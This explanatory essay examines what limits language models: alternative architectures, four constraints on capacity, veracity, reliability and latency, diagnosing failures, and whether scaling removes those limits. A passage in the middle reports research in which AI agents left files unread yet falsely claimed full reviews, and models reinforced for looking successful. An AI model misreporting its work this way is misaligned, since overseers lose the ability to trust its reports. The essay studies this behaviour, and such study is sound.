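Very small looped networks attracted attention in 2025 for their results on puzzles. The Hierarchical Reasoning Model, with 27 million parameters, scored about 40% on the first set of Chollet's ARC puzzles, according to its developers. The Tiny Recursive Model later scored about 45% with 7 million parameters. ARC Prize, the organisation that runs the ARC competition, measured 32% for the hierarchical model on puzzles it keeps private. It also found that an ordinary transformer of similar size did almost as well in the same training setup. Most of the gain came from refining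 the answer repeatedly and from training on the worked examples that accompany the test puzzles. These results are good evidence that repeated computation can replace many parameters on narrow tasks, but weak evidence about general assistants, because each network learned one type of puzzle and could not hold a conversation or recall facts about the world.

### Diffusion language models

A diffusion language model usually starts with a row of blanks and predicts all of them at once. It keeps some of the predictions, often those with the highest probability, and predicts the rest again using the words it kept. Some versions can also replace words they chose earlier.

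The main benefit of diffusion language models is lower latency. At 1.6 milliseconds per pass, as in the earlier worked example, an autoregressive model needs 102 milliseconds to write 64 tokens. A diffusion model that fills in all 64 over eight passes needs about 13 milliseconds, as long as the chip has enough idle arithmetic units to process the 64 positions together. On a busy server, other requests occupy those units, so the advantage shrinks, as it does with speculative decoding.

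Words chosen in the same pass may not fit together. Suppose "San Francisco" and "Los Angeles" are equally likely answers. If the model picks both words at once, independently of each other, half the results will be "San Angeles" or "Los Francisco". More passes reduce such errors but take longer.

Fewer passes also mean fewer consecutive steps of computation. With eight passes, a diffusion model has eight rounds in which to use earlier results, compared with 64 for a model that writes one token at a time. Xu and Sato think diffusion is promising because it combines parallel computation with random choices, but they leave the analysis to future work.

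Most diffusion language models use transformer layers, so comparing them with ordinary language models tests the effect of generating one token at a time more than the effect of the architecture. Their reported scaling exponents are similar to those of ordinary models, which suggests that both types improve with scale at about the same rate. One type could still need several times as much computation to reach the same performance.

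### LeCun's alternative and world models

LeCun's joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA) turns each part of an input, such as a video, into a vector and learns to predict the vector of a missing or later part. In a video of a ball rolling under a tree, a model that predicts pixels has to account for every moving leaf, while a JEPA can leave out the leaves and keep the path of the ball.

LeCun wants to use such predictions in a world model, a system that predicts how its surroundings will change. If the model also predicts the effects of actions, an agent can simulate several actions and choose the one with the best predicted result. This could make the agent more reliable, because it can reject a bad action before taking it. Simulation also adds latency, because the agent has to run the model for every action it considers.

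The evidence so far comes mainly from simple physical tasks. Transformer reports that a robot using Meta's V-JEPA 2 learned to move specific objects on command without having seen them before. Simulating actions in advance currently works only for fairly short, specific tasks. LeCun's company, AMI Labs, aims to build world models that work in many settings, but these are still a proposal. In theory, they could also plan abstract projects such as entering a new market.

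V-JEPA 2 is built from transformer layers, so its success supports LeCun's choice of training objective but not the claim that the transformer must be replaced. A comparison with language models at equal compute would be hard to interpret, because V-JEPA 2 on its own doesn't write text or answer factual questions.

### Which failures would remain

The bounds on hallucination and the incentive to guess do not depend on the architecture, so both would also apply to models with Mamba layers, loops or diffusion. For example, replacing attention would not help a model give the birthday of someone its training text never mentions. A JEPA that outputs only vectors makes no statements that could be false, but the same problems would arise once developers connected it to a system that answers questions.

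A purely recurrent model could even be less accurate than a transformer about documents in its prompt. If its state has lost the line in a guideline that sets a dose at 15 milligrams per kilogram, the model may make up a number. Hybrids reduce this risk because their attention layers can still look up the line.

Reliability tests that only observe what an agent does, such as those of Rabanser and colleagues, work for any architecture. Merrill and colleagues did not study whether switching to a hybrid architecture changes how a model behaves in safety tests.

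LeCun's argument about accumulating errors also applies to world models, because a world model that simulates several actions must feed each predicted state into the next prediction. A robot can limit this accumulation by looking at the real scene after each action and planning again.

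## Whether the four constraints are distinct

Two constraints can be told apart if a system can fail on either one without failing on the other. The nurse's drug-dose assistant could do this for all six pairs. (These cases are invented.)

| Pair | Only the first fails | Only the second fails |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity and veracity | It lacks the dose and says so | It has stored the right dose but states a wrong one |
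| Capacity and reliability | It fails every time on files too long for its context window | It solves the same task in six runs out of ten |
| Capacity and latency | It says at once that the file is too long | It needs two minutes to find the right dose when the nurse has thirty seconds |
| Veracity and reliability | It gives the same wrong dose every time | It gives the right dose in some runs and declines in others |
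| Veracity and latency | It gives a wrong dose at once | It gives the right dose too late |
| Reliability and latency | It answers at once but is right only in some runs | It is right every time and late every time |

Researchers have observed several of these cases in real models. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) calls an error self-consistent if a model gives the same wrong answer in 15 random samples and again when the software always picks the most likely token. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) found that more consistent models were more prone to a set of known medical mistakes, after adjusting for medical knowledge, but that within a single model, consistency on a topic did not predict mistakes on it.

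In the opposite case, an agent has the ability but does not always use it. *Aegis* (2025) describes agents that failed at simple comparisons in the middle of a task, although the same model did them correctly every time when given the step alone. The paper attributes these failures to distracting material in the context. They could also be attributed to a shortage of effective context, which would make them capacity failures.

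The clearest evidence of answers that are right but late comes from *Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026), which tests models on a simulated smartphone whose clock keeps running while the model generates text. One task is to message some colleagues and order a cab if nobody replies within three minutes. GPT-5 at high reasoning effort solved 0.0% of the timed tasks, and 34.4% when the simulator did not count generation time. The other two-thirds therefore failed for reasons besides generation time.

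### Attempts to reduce one constraint to another

Veracity is distinct from capacity because a model can hold the right answer in its parameters and still answer falsely. *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations* (Simhi, Herzig and colleagues, 2024) found that this happens often.

Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, measured this problem in 13 models, using 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as stored if the model could supply it when given the article's text leading up to it. They counted it as known only if the model could also answer four questions about it that differed in wording and direction (where Oasis played their first gig, and which band played its first gig at that club). The leading models had stored 95–98% of the facts but could not recall 25–33% without reasoning first.

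Part of this gap comes from the definitions, because a model had to pass one of two tests to count as storing a fact but four tests to count as knowing it. Wikipedia is also a common source of training text, so failure to store a fact probably explains a larger share of errors about obscure facts. Still, reasoning recovered 40–65% of the facts that models had stored but did not directly know. *Beyond Reasoning* (2026) reports that rewarding a model's rare correct answers through reinforcement learning can make such facts easier to recall without adding new ones.

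A model that cannot recall a drug's dose can either guess or decline to answer, and the amount it can store does not determine which it does. Veracity therefore does not reduce to capacity, even if poor recall counts as a lack of capacity.

Another proposal is that an agent is unreliable only when it misreports its own work, so honest reports would be enough. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos et al., 2026) tested 12 models on reviewing sets of files, such as the code of a billing service. All the files fitted into every model's context window. In 67.9% of the 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file entirely unread. It admitted this in only 19.6% of those runs, and in the rest it either claimed a full review or did not mention the gap.

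Honest reports did not make the reviews better. Agents that admitted gaps missed 77% of the planted defects, compared with 58% for agents that falsely claimed a full review and 32% for agents that opened every file. Admissions were more common in a task whose defects were hard to find, which raises the 77% figure. Requiring agents to delegate part of the work to others made complete reviews more common, but 83–100% of the remaining incomplete reviews were still misleading. Smyth and colleagues designed the tasks to elicit this behaviour, so the rates may be lower in other work. The delegation result still shows that a change can improve the work without improving the honesty of the report.

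The strongest case for treating two of the constraints as one concerns latency and capacity, because a deadline limits how many tokens a model can write. In *Late but Valuable*, Barazandeh, Lundell and Lugo-Martinez (2026) ran the small model Qwen3-8B on one chip and raised the number of simultaneous requests from 8 to 56. The longest answer that would fit into 45 seconds fell from about 1,500 tokens to 600, and the share of reasoned answers that arrived on time fell from 79.2% to 1.4%. The heavier load in effect reduced what the model could compute, although its weights had not changed. Unlike a gap in the model's knowledge, though, this loss disappears on a faster or less busy machine.

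### Diagnosing a failing system

Reading the transcript of a failed run is a poor way to find the cause. *Do Tool Calls Execute as Intended?* (2026) points out that a log may not show what each piece of software received, so a reader can blame the model for a change that happened after its request. The paper reports that AI judges working from failure logs scored at most 0.04 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, while the paper's own method scored 0.77.

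It is more informative to change the system and run the task again:

1. Repeat the run several times with nothing changed.
2. Supply the missing fact in the context.
3. Allow more reasoning.
4. Relax the deadline.
5. Permit abstention, by telling the model that it may say "I don't know".

The unchanged repeats have to come first because every later test also reruns the task. If a task succeeds in half of all runs, a change that has no effect will still appear to fix it about half the time.

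Suppose an assistant attempts 1,000 tasks once each and fails 300, with 270 wrong answers and 30 late ones. (All numbers in this example are invented.) The developers then rerun the failed tasks five times each in every condition they test, and count a task as solved if most runs succeed. With nothing changed, 40 of the 300 are solved, so those failures were due to chance, which is a reliability problem. The developers then try the next three changes, alone and together, on the other 260.

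| What solves the task | Persistent failures |
|---|---|
| Supplying the fact | 70 |
| Either supplying the fact or allowing more reasoning | 40 |
| Allowing more reasoning | 30 |
| Allowing more reasoning and relaxing the deadline, but neither alone | 50 |
| Relaxing the deadline | 30 |
| None of these | 40 |

As the only change, supplying the fact solves 110 tasks, more reasoning solves 70 and a later deadline solves 30. These figures add up to 210 but count 40 tasks twice, so single changes solve 170 different tasks. Another 50 need two changes at once, so all three changes together solve 220, which is close to 210 only by coincidence. Developers who tried only single changes would conclude that 90 failures could not be fixed, when the true number is 40.

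The overlaps also limit what the developers can say about causes. In the 40 tasks that either change alone solves, the model may have stored the fact but been unable to recall it without help. In the 50 that need both changes, extra reasoning makes the answer right but late, so blaming only the reasoning or only the deadline would be misleading.

Abstentions need to be counted separately because they solve no tasks. Suppose the assistant, once allowed to abstain, declines 150 of the 270 tasks it had answered wrongly and 60 of the 700 it had answered correctly. Wrong answers then fall to 120 and correct answers to 640.

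The developers should also test the 700 successes, since some may have been lucky and a change can break others. Three changes give eight combinations, including no change, so running all 1,000 tasks five times with each combination takes 40,000 runs.

Giving a model a tool can make it much less accurate. In *Are Tools All We Need?*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2026) gave models school mathematics problems padded with irrelevant text and introduced a calculator in stages. Qwen3-4B got 85% right by reasoning without tools, and almost the same when it only had to write in the format used for tool calls. When it had to call a dummy tool that returned nothing useful, its accuracy fell to 31%. A working calculator raised it only to 52%. The dummy tool may have confused the model, so the drop to 31% probably overstates how much the calling procedure itself reduces accuracy.

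Even a tool that gave the right answer did not always help. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the calculator's output with the correct final answer, GPT-4.1 mini scored 82%, below the 91% it achieved without any tool. Testing only the calculator's arithmetic would not have revealed this drop.

### A thirty-second budget

Many remedies for one constraint make another worse. Reasoning, voting among several answers and searching all take time. A model that abstains when it is unsure withholds some correct answers, and larger models usually generate text more slowly.

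Suppose the nurse needs a dose within 30 seconds, and the model writes 100 tokens per second. Searching for the guideline takes 2 seconds, the first token takes 1, reasoning takes 1,500 tokens and the answer takes 100. (These numbers are also invented.)

| Plan | Time in seconds | On time? |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 2 + 1 + 15 + 1 = 19 | Yes |
| One attempt, then a check that takes 800 tokens | 19 + 1 + 8 = 28 | Yes |
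| Three attempts in turn, then a vote | 2 + 3 × 17 = 53 | No |
| Three attempts at once, if this halves the speed | 2 + 1 + 30 + 2 = 35 | No |
| A larger model that is half as fast | 2 + 1 + 30 + 2 = 35 | No |

On an idle server, three simultaneous attempts might still take only about 19 seconds. But Barazandeh and colleagues' server generated each answer about half as fast with 56 requests as with 8. The developer has time for a check or a longer chain of thought, but not both. With the larger model, the developer would have to cut the reasoning to 1,250 tokens.

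### Accuracy against time

Froger and colleagues measured this trade-off by running GPT-5 at several levels of reasoning effort. The table shows the percentage of tasks it solved.

| Reasoning effort | Carrying out instructions | Searching for information | Timed tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal | 31.9 | 26.2 | 5.2 |
| Low | 52.7 | 64.2 | 2.3 |
| High | 69.2 | 79.6 | 0.0 |

Barazandeh and colleagues found that the best model also depends on the deadline. In their simulated laboratory, a model accepts or rejects a sample, and the system rejects it if the answer is late. Accepting a good sample earns one point, accepting a bad one loses one, and rejecting earns roughly nothing. With 2.1 seconds allowed, Claude Sonnet 5.5 without reasoning earned 0.284 points per decision. The more capable Claude Opus 5.5, which reasoned first, earned only 0.047 because most of its answers were late. Without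 a deadline, Opus's answers would have earned 0.454, close to the 0.476 of a perfect decision-maker. A faster version of Opus, at twice the price per token, did best at deadlines of four seconds or more.

Longer reasoning can make answers worse even when there is no deadline. Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025), in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*, tested 14 models on factual questions without access to search. On SimpleQA, GPT-5 mini's rate of false answers rose by more than 15 percentage points as its reasoning grew from about 300 to 3,300 tokens. The rate rose by 25 points for gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, and 95% of its new false answers were to questions it had previously declined. In one case, the model started with a date that was "maybe" right, invented supporting details and became "fairly sure". Grok-3 mini gave fewer false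 answers with longer reasoning, mostly because it declined more often.

Some reasoning helps a model recall what it has stored, as Calderon and colleagues found, but adding more soon stops helping. In Zhao, Hooi and Ng's tests, Gemini 2.5's accuracy on SimpleQA rose by more than six points when its reasoning budget grew from 256 to 1,024 tokens, but did not improve again at 2,048.

These results do not mean that reasoning is generally harmful. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) had to construct special tasks in which longer reasoning lowered accuracy, because standard arithmetic tests did not show the effect. In *Learning to Reason in Real-Time* (2026), every reasoning method performed worse as time pressure rose, but agents that had learned to reason under time limits matched or beat an agent that did not reason, even under extreme pressure.

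### Measurements, remedies and causes

The four constraints are distinct as measurements, since a system can score well on one and badly on another. But predicting their combined effect requires scores from the same runs. In one of Barazandeh and colleagues' tests, Claude Haiku 5.5 reasoned through 1,200 samples, and 45% of its answers met the 2.1-second deadline. Its answers were worth 0.16 points on average, so multiplying the two figures predicts 0.073 points per decision. The system earned only 0.023, because the late answers were worth 0.25 on average and the on-time ones 0.05. The model tended to take longest on the decisions where reasoning was most valuable. Comparing only similar decisions reduced the error, but the prediction was still about twice the true value. A repeat with 300 new samples also produced an overestimate.

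The four constraints are only partly distinct in how they can be remedied. A faster chip helps only with latency, while a retrieved document can make up for either a missing fact or poor recall.

The four constraints do not have independent causes. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, switched reasoning on and off in two Qwen3 models without changing their weights. With reasoning on, the share of problems that the models got wrong at least about half the time fell from 37% to 14%. The remaining errors also became more alike, which makes them harder to correct by majority vote. On one mathematics test, the chance that two wrong answers to the same problem matched rose from 38% to 51% for the smaller model. Reasoning therefore changed both accuracy and consistency, and its extra tokens added latency.

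Training may be another shared cause. Smyth and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that it rewards agents for appearing to finish their work, much as ordinary grading rewards a model for guessing a birthday. They note that OpenAI blamed an earlier model's false claims about its own actions on graders that rewarded attempts that looked successful, and that OpenAI responded by rewarding admissions of failure. The later GPT-5.6 models still gave misleading reports in 93.6% of their incomplete reviews.

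## Whether scaling alone removes the limits

A limit can shrink with scale and still require too much compute to overcome. If error falls in proportion to C^(−a), where C is the training compute, halving the error takes 2^(1/a) times as much compute. That is four times as much when a = 0.5 and 1,024 times as much when a = 0.1. Cutting the error to a tenth takes 100 times as much compute when a = 0.5 and ten billion times as much when a = 0.1.

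### Coveney and Succi's wall

Coveney and Succi (2025), in *The wall confronting large language models*, argue that scaling takes too many resources to reach the reliability that science needs. Their exponents for how fast error falls with scale come from OpenAI's 2020 study, which found 0.075 for parameters, 0.095 for data and 0.05 for compute. They round these up to 0.1. Monte Carlo simulation, which estimates a quantity from random samples, has an exponent of 0.5, and scientists already consider that slow. Coveney and Succi do not claim that progress has stopped, and they accept that language models have not reached a wall, which they define as the point where more resources make the results worse.

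They suspect that the exponents are small because of the same nonlinearity that lets a transformer learn. This nonlinearity can turn inputs that follow a bell curve into outputs with "fat tails", where extreme values are much more common, and averaging out those extremes takes far more data. They illustrate this with a two-neuron network but concede that outputs that don't follow a bell curve need not have fat tails, so the explanation is a conjecture.

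A bigger problem is that these exponents describe the loss, and the 2020 formula had no floor. In the formula that Besiroglu and colleagues fitted, the floor is 1.817 and Chinchilla's loss is 1.974. Halving the total loss to 0.987 is therefore impossible at any price, because even a perfect predictor of text cannot get below 1.817. A developer can reduce only the 0.157 above the floor. If parameters and data grow together in the best proportion, this removable part falls with an exponent of

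$$\frac{\alpha\beta}{\alpha+\beta} = \frac{0.3478 \times 0.3658}{0.3478 + 0.3658} \approx 0.178$$

so halving it takes about 49 times the compute. Even this exponent may change at larger scales, since *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats scaling laws as local empirical models, not universal theorems.

Succi, Coveney and Hansen (2026), in *On the Smallness of the Large Language Models Scaling Exponents*, reply that the case for scaling remains weak even with a floor. They calculate a "running" exponent, roughly the percentage by which the total loss falls when resources grow by 1%. It drops from about 1/3 to below 0.1 as the floor comes to make up most of the loss. By the constants above, Chinchilla's running exponent for compute is only about 0.014. But a model that predicted text perfectly would have a running exponent of zero because it could not improve, so a small running exponent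 cannot show that many mistakes remain.

Succi and colleagues also cite a theory in which the exponent is about 4/d, where d is the number of independent dimensions in the data. They put d at around 100 for language models, which gives an exponent of 0.04. However, they introduce 4/d as a lower bound, so the actual exponent could be larger. The fitted exponent of 0.35 for parameters would correspond to only about 11 dimensions.

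### From loss to wrong answers

Coveney and Succi themselves call the loss a "pseudo-metric", because predicting the wrong word often does no harm. They also restrict their argument to language models without trained reasoning. Researchers have to measure wrong answers directly to find out what it takes to make a model reliable.

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, compared training compute with scores on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, for 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. After controlling for release date and developer, they found that ten times the compute added 0.79 to the log-odds of a right answer. At this rate, halving the odds of a mistake (the number of wrong answers for each right one) takes 10^(ln 2/0.79), or about 7.5, times the compute.

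| Quantity | Exponent | Compute to halve it | Compute to cut it to a tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total loss, 2020 formula | 0.05 | About a million times | 10²⁰ times |
| Coveney and Succi's rounded value | 0.1 | 1,024 times | 10 billion times |
| Loss above the floor | 0.18 | 49 times | About 400,000 times |
| Odds of a mistake on MMLU-Pro | 0.34 | 7.5 times | About 820 times |
| Monte Carlo error | 0.5 | 4 times | 100 times |

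The MMLU-Pro figure comes from comparing many different models, not from scaling up one design. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, ran a more controlled test. They trained transformers with up to 17 billion parameters by a fixed recipe and found that accuracy Q on each of twelve benchmarks followed

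$$-\ln Q = \frac{A}{C^{\alpha}}$$

When accuracy is high, −ln Q is almost equal to the error rate (0.0202 at 98% accuracy), so the error rate falls as a power of compute. A and α differ between benchmarks. Curves fitted to smaller runs predicted the accuracy of runs with up to 6.7 times the compute to within two percentage points on average, but they were off by 5.6 points on GSM8K, a benchmark of school mathematics problems.

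Krajewski and colleagues' law is more encouraging than Lourie and colleagues' finding that only 39% of tasks scaled in a simple way. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) also notes several other papers that document failed forecasts. The results are compatible because the law holds only for a fixed mixture of training data and above a minimum amount of compute that differs by task. The law also doesn't establish whether some error would remain with unlimited compute. Its formula assumes none would, and models of this size make too many mistakes to test that assumption.

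### Majumdar's reliability ceiling

Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, describes a limit that no amount of compute can remove. The reliability ceiling of a task is

$$R^* = \frac{I(X;Y)}{H(Y)}$$

X is the prompt and Y is the correct output. H(Y), the entropy, is the average number of bits needed to identify the correct output without the prompt. I(X;Y), the mutual information, is the number of those bits that the prompt supplies.

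If a child's correct dose is equally likely to be any of eight amounts, identifying it takes three bits. A prompt that rules out all but two amounts supplies two of those bits, so R* is 2/3. A guess between the two remaining doses is right half the time, so R* is not the success rate.

The ceiling applies to every architecture because the proof's only assumption is that the model has no information about the correct output except what is in the prompt. Processing can lose information but cannot create it, a result known as the data processing inequality. The ceiling is therefore no reason to prefer another design to the transformer.

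Added context raises the ceiling. If the nurse also gives the child's exact weight, the prompt supplies the missing third bit and R* becomes 1. Retrieved documents and tool results work the same way, but Majumdar proves that they can close only the part of the gap that comes from missing information. In creative writing, for example, part of the gap comes from differences in taste, which no document can settle.

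For a fully specified task, the prompt determines the answer, so I(X;Y) equals H(Y) and the ceiling R* is 1. Majumdar's examples are arithmetic, formal proofs and completely specified code, with programs that behave identically counted as the same output. A ceiling of 1 does not rule out success on these tasks, but it does not guarantee it. For example, a model may still get the product of two 1,000-digit numbers wrong.

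Rare facts are harder to classify. A person's full name and identity determine their birthday, which suggests a ceiling of 1 even if the model's training text never mentions the date. Majumdar instead treats missing world knowledge as missing context. On that view, a fact stored in the weights also supplies information beyond the prompt, so a larger model could exceed a ceiling calculated from the prompt alone.

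Majumdar also found that the top models had similar scores on most writing tests in public benchmarks, well below the maximum. On the mathematics tests where their scores were similar, they were nearly perfect. This fits the theory, but models can also score alike because they share training data or because the graders are inconsistent. Majumdar acknowledges that nobody can observe R* directly.

### How much error is too much?

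An error rate matters only if it exceeds what the task can tolerate. Mertens and colleagues estimate that a model that gets 80% of MMLU-Pro questions right would need about 11,500 times the training compute to reach 99%, and nearly ten million times to reach 99.9%. Training compute for the best models in their data grew by a factor of about 5,000 in roughly two years. Given that growth, 99% looks demanding but conceivable, and 99.9% looks unattainable through training compute alone. Coveney and Succi's conclusion is therefore plausible for work with very strict standards, even though their exponent is probably too small.

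These figures assume that the same curve continues to near-perfect scores, where flawed questions would also affect the results. They cover only one attempt by a model without a scaffold. A scaffold that can check or vote on each step, as MAKER did, can do much better.

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* showed that small gains in accuracy per step can greatly increase the length of task a system can finish. However, these gains take a lot of compute. If errors are independent and nothing repairs them, a system must halve its error rate per step to finish tasks twice as long. If that error rate falls in proportion to compute^(-a), halving it takes 2^(1/a) times the compute.

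METR's 50% time horizon grew about twelvefold in the year between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.6. If errors per step fell as a power of training compute with an exponent of 0.1, that growth would have required about 60 billion (12¹⁰) times as much compute. No developer increased compute by anywhere near that much. Either the exponent for these tasks is much larger, or something other than training compute produced most of the gain.

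### The record since 2025

Scores on several difficult tests have risen too quickly for any of them to serve as lasting evidence of a limit.

| Measure | Earlier result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 (research-level mathematics) | About 5% in July 2025 | 97.6% for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 |
| ARC-AGI-3 (unfamiliar interactive games) | 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.6 in March 2026 | 62.7% for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 |
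| Epoch Capabilities Index (many benchmarks combined) | 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 | 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 |

The two FrontierMath scores, which the Chinese technology site QbitAI reported, are not strictly comparable because Epoch AI revised the benchmark in June 2026. It corrected errors affecting 42% of all FrontierMath problems, and Tier 4 shrank from 50 problems to 43. But if Tier 4 originally had the same share of faulty problems, a perfect system could still have scored 58% on it, so the corrections explain only a small part of the rise from 5%.

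People can solve every game in ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize measured 30.2% for Claude Opus 5 in July, between the two results in the table. On a single day, it measured GPT-6 Astra at 62.7% with its standard software and 99.9% with software that had context-management features designed by OpenAI. The table gives the lower score because using the standard software makes it the fairer comparison with other models. The 37-point difference comes from the software, not from scaling the model.

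Epoch AI's index shows no slowdown. It rose about 16 points a year between GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra, close to Epoch AI's figure of 14 points a year since September 2024. However, all three measures track success on tests, and a model can score high on any of them and still give inconsistent or slow answers.

### What scaling contributed

It is difficult to tell how much of this progress came from scaling. As Li notes, closed developers do not disclose parameter counts, so outsiders must estimate their training compute. Developers also changed the training data, algorithms, reinforcement learning, tools and scaffolds between models.

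The best evidence for scaling comes from Mertens and colleagues, who attribute 80–90% of the performance of the leading models in their data to training compute. Between Llama 2 70B and GPT-4.5, compute grew almost 5,000-fold, while algorithmic improvements shared across the industry were equivalent to only 7.5 times more compute. But even after they allowed for developer and release date, a model at the 90th percentile of efficiency got 41 times as much out of its compute as a model at the 10th.

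Their data ends in March 2025, just before OpenAI broke the pattern with GPT-5. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't* estimates that GPT-5's final training run took less compute than GPT-4.5's, because OpenAI concentrated on post-training. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, each earlier GPT was roughly 100 times larger than the one before, and at that rate GPT-5's pretraining would have required 10²⁷ operations.

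Coveney and Succi treat GPT-4.5 as an example of diminishing returns. In *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting*, the blogger tmychow extrapolated from eight Llama 3 models with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters and found that GPT-4.5 performed at least as well as expected for its pretraining compute. Both can be right, because GPT-4.5 may have improved as much as the trend predicted for ten times GPT-4's compute, while OpenAI could have improved it more by spending the same money on post-training.

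GPT-5 is therefore evidence that progress does not require a larger final training run each time. It is weaker evidence against scaling in general, because reinforcement learning is another way to scale compute. Epoch AI estimates that developing GPT-5 probably took more compute than developing GPT-4.5, counting experiments, and that OpenAI's spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. Epoch AI expected OpenAI to return to larger training runs after learning how to scale post-training productively.

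### Which kind of scaling helps with which constraint

| Scaling | Capacity | Veracity | Reliability | Latency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | Eases | Eases for rare facts | Mixed | Worsens |
| Data | Eases for skills and facts it covers | Eases for repeated facts | Little direct evidence | Can ease |
| Reinforcement learning | Eases on checkable tasks | Depends on the reward | Eases on checkable tasks | Often worsens |
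| Computation at the time of use | Eases | Mixed | Eases where votes or checks work | Worsens |

Li found that models with more parameters store more facts. More layers also let a model take more consecutive steps in one forward pass. But Li cites an estimate by Lu and colleagues that memorising all the facts in Wikidata, a public database, would take about a trillion parameters and 100 passes over the data.

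The evidence on whether more parameters improve reliability is less favourable. IBM's *Large(r) language models* describes a *Nature* paper in which researchers at the Polytechnic University of Valencia suggested that language models may become less reliable as they grow. Newer measurements by Rabanser and colleagues show improvement overall, but smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones. Larger models are also slower.

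More data can reduce that delay by making a smaller model good enough. Under Besiroglu and colleagues' formula, a model half the size of Chinchilla would reach the same loss with 2.6 times the data. It would take about 30% more compute to train, but would generate tokens for a single user almost twice as fast when loading the weights is the bottleneck.

The choice of data can matter more than the amount. Krajewski and colleagues also trained models only on C4, a collection of web text. These models improved predictably on general questions but remained at chance level on code and mathematics. Further scaling on C4 alone might eventually have helped, but adding code and mathematics to the data improved performance on them within the same range of compute.

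Reinforcement learning improves performance on tasks that developers can score, such as mathematics and software. Its effect on truthfulness depends on whether the reward penalises confident guesses. A system that succeeds more often on a single attempt is also more dependable, but models often achieve this by writing more reasoning tokens, which take time to generate.

Using more computation at inference is the most direct way around a transformer's fixed number of layers. It is less dependable for factual questions, as GPT-5 mini's SimpleQA results showed.

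Repeated attempts help most when the model is well trained. For programming problems, Krajewski and colleagues found that the chance of at least one success in k attempts follows a power law in k, with a steeper slope for models trained with more compute. Benefiting from repeated attempts still requires a test that can identify the correct program.

### Data, power and money

Even where scaling works, a developer may not be able to get enough training text. Halving the removable loss in Besiroglu and colleagues' formula takes 6.7 times as much text, along with a larger model. Starting from the 33 trillion tokens DeepSeek used, one halving would take about 220 trillion tokens and a second almost 1,500 trillion. The supply of human writing does not grow nearly that fast. Developers can repeat texts or generate new ones, but Coveney and Succi warn that models trained on synthetic text may accumulate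 one another's errors. Reinforcement learning needs less text but requires tasks with checkable answers.

The power needed depends heavily on the scaling exponent. In September 2026, Epoch AI ranked Colossus 2 as the largest operating AI data centre, at about 946 megawatts. If one training run used all of that power, a larger run with the same type of chip and the same training time would need about 7 gigawatts to halve the odds of a mistake at Mertens and colleagues' rate, and 46 gigawatts to halve the removable loss. With Coveney and Succi's exponent, a halving would take 970 gigawatts, roughly twice the average electricity use of the United States. More efficient chips and longer training runs would lower all three figures.

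Spending cannot keep growing at its present rate for long. Tom's Hardware reported that Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to invest about $725 billion in 2026, up 77% from 2025. Nine more years of growth at that rate would bring their annual investment to roughly the current output of the world economy. Investors would have to decide well before then whether the returns justified the cost.

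An older forum post, *Scaling of AI training runs will slow down after GPT-5*, predicted that land and energy shortages and construction times would slow the growth of training runs unless GPT-5 could do useful research. It also predicted that most later gains would come from software. GPT-5 did use less training compute, but Epoch AI attributes this to OpenAI's choice to focus on post-training, not to a shortage of land or power. Investment in data centres has kept rising since.

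Forecasters disagree about how fast AI will progress. Mertens and colleagues warn that frontier progress may slow significantly if compute stops growing at its historical rate. Toby Ord, who proposed the half-life model of AI agents, expects "appreciable slowing" from 2027. But Anthropic wrote in June 2026 that if the trend in time horizons continues, AI systems could in 2027 handle tasks that take a person weeks. Experts surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute gave a median date of 2050 for AGI, assuming it arrives this century. However, the institute thinks recent benchmark results suggest that the median expert substantially underestimates progress.

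Better algorithms could make up for slower growth in compute, particularly if AI systems help find them. But researchers also need compute to test their ideas. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* concludes from media reports that OpenAI used most of its 2024 compute for experiments, not for final training runs or serving users. A shortage of chips or electricity would therefore also slow the search for better algorithms.
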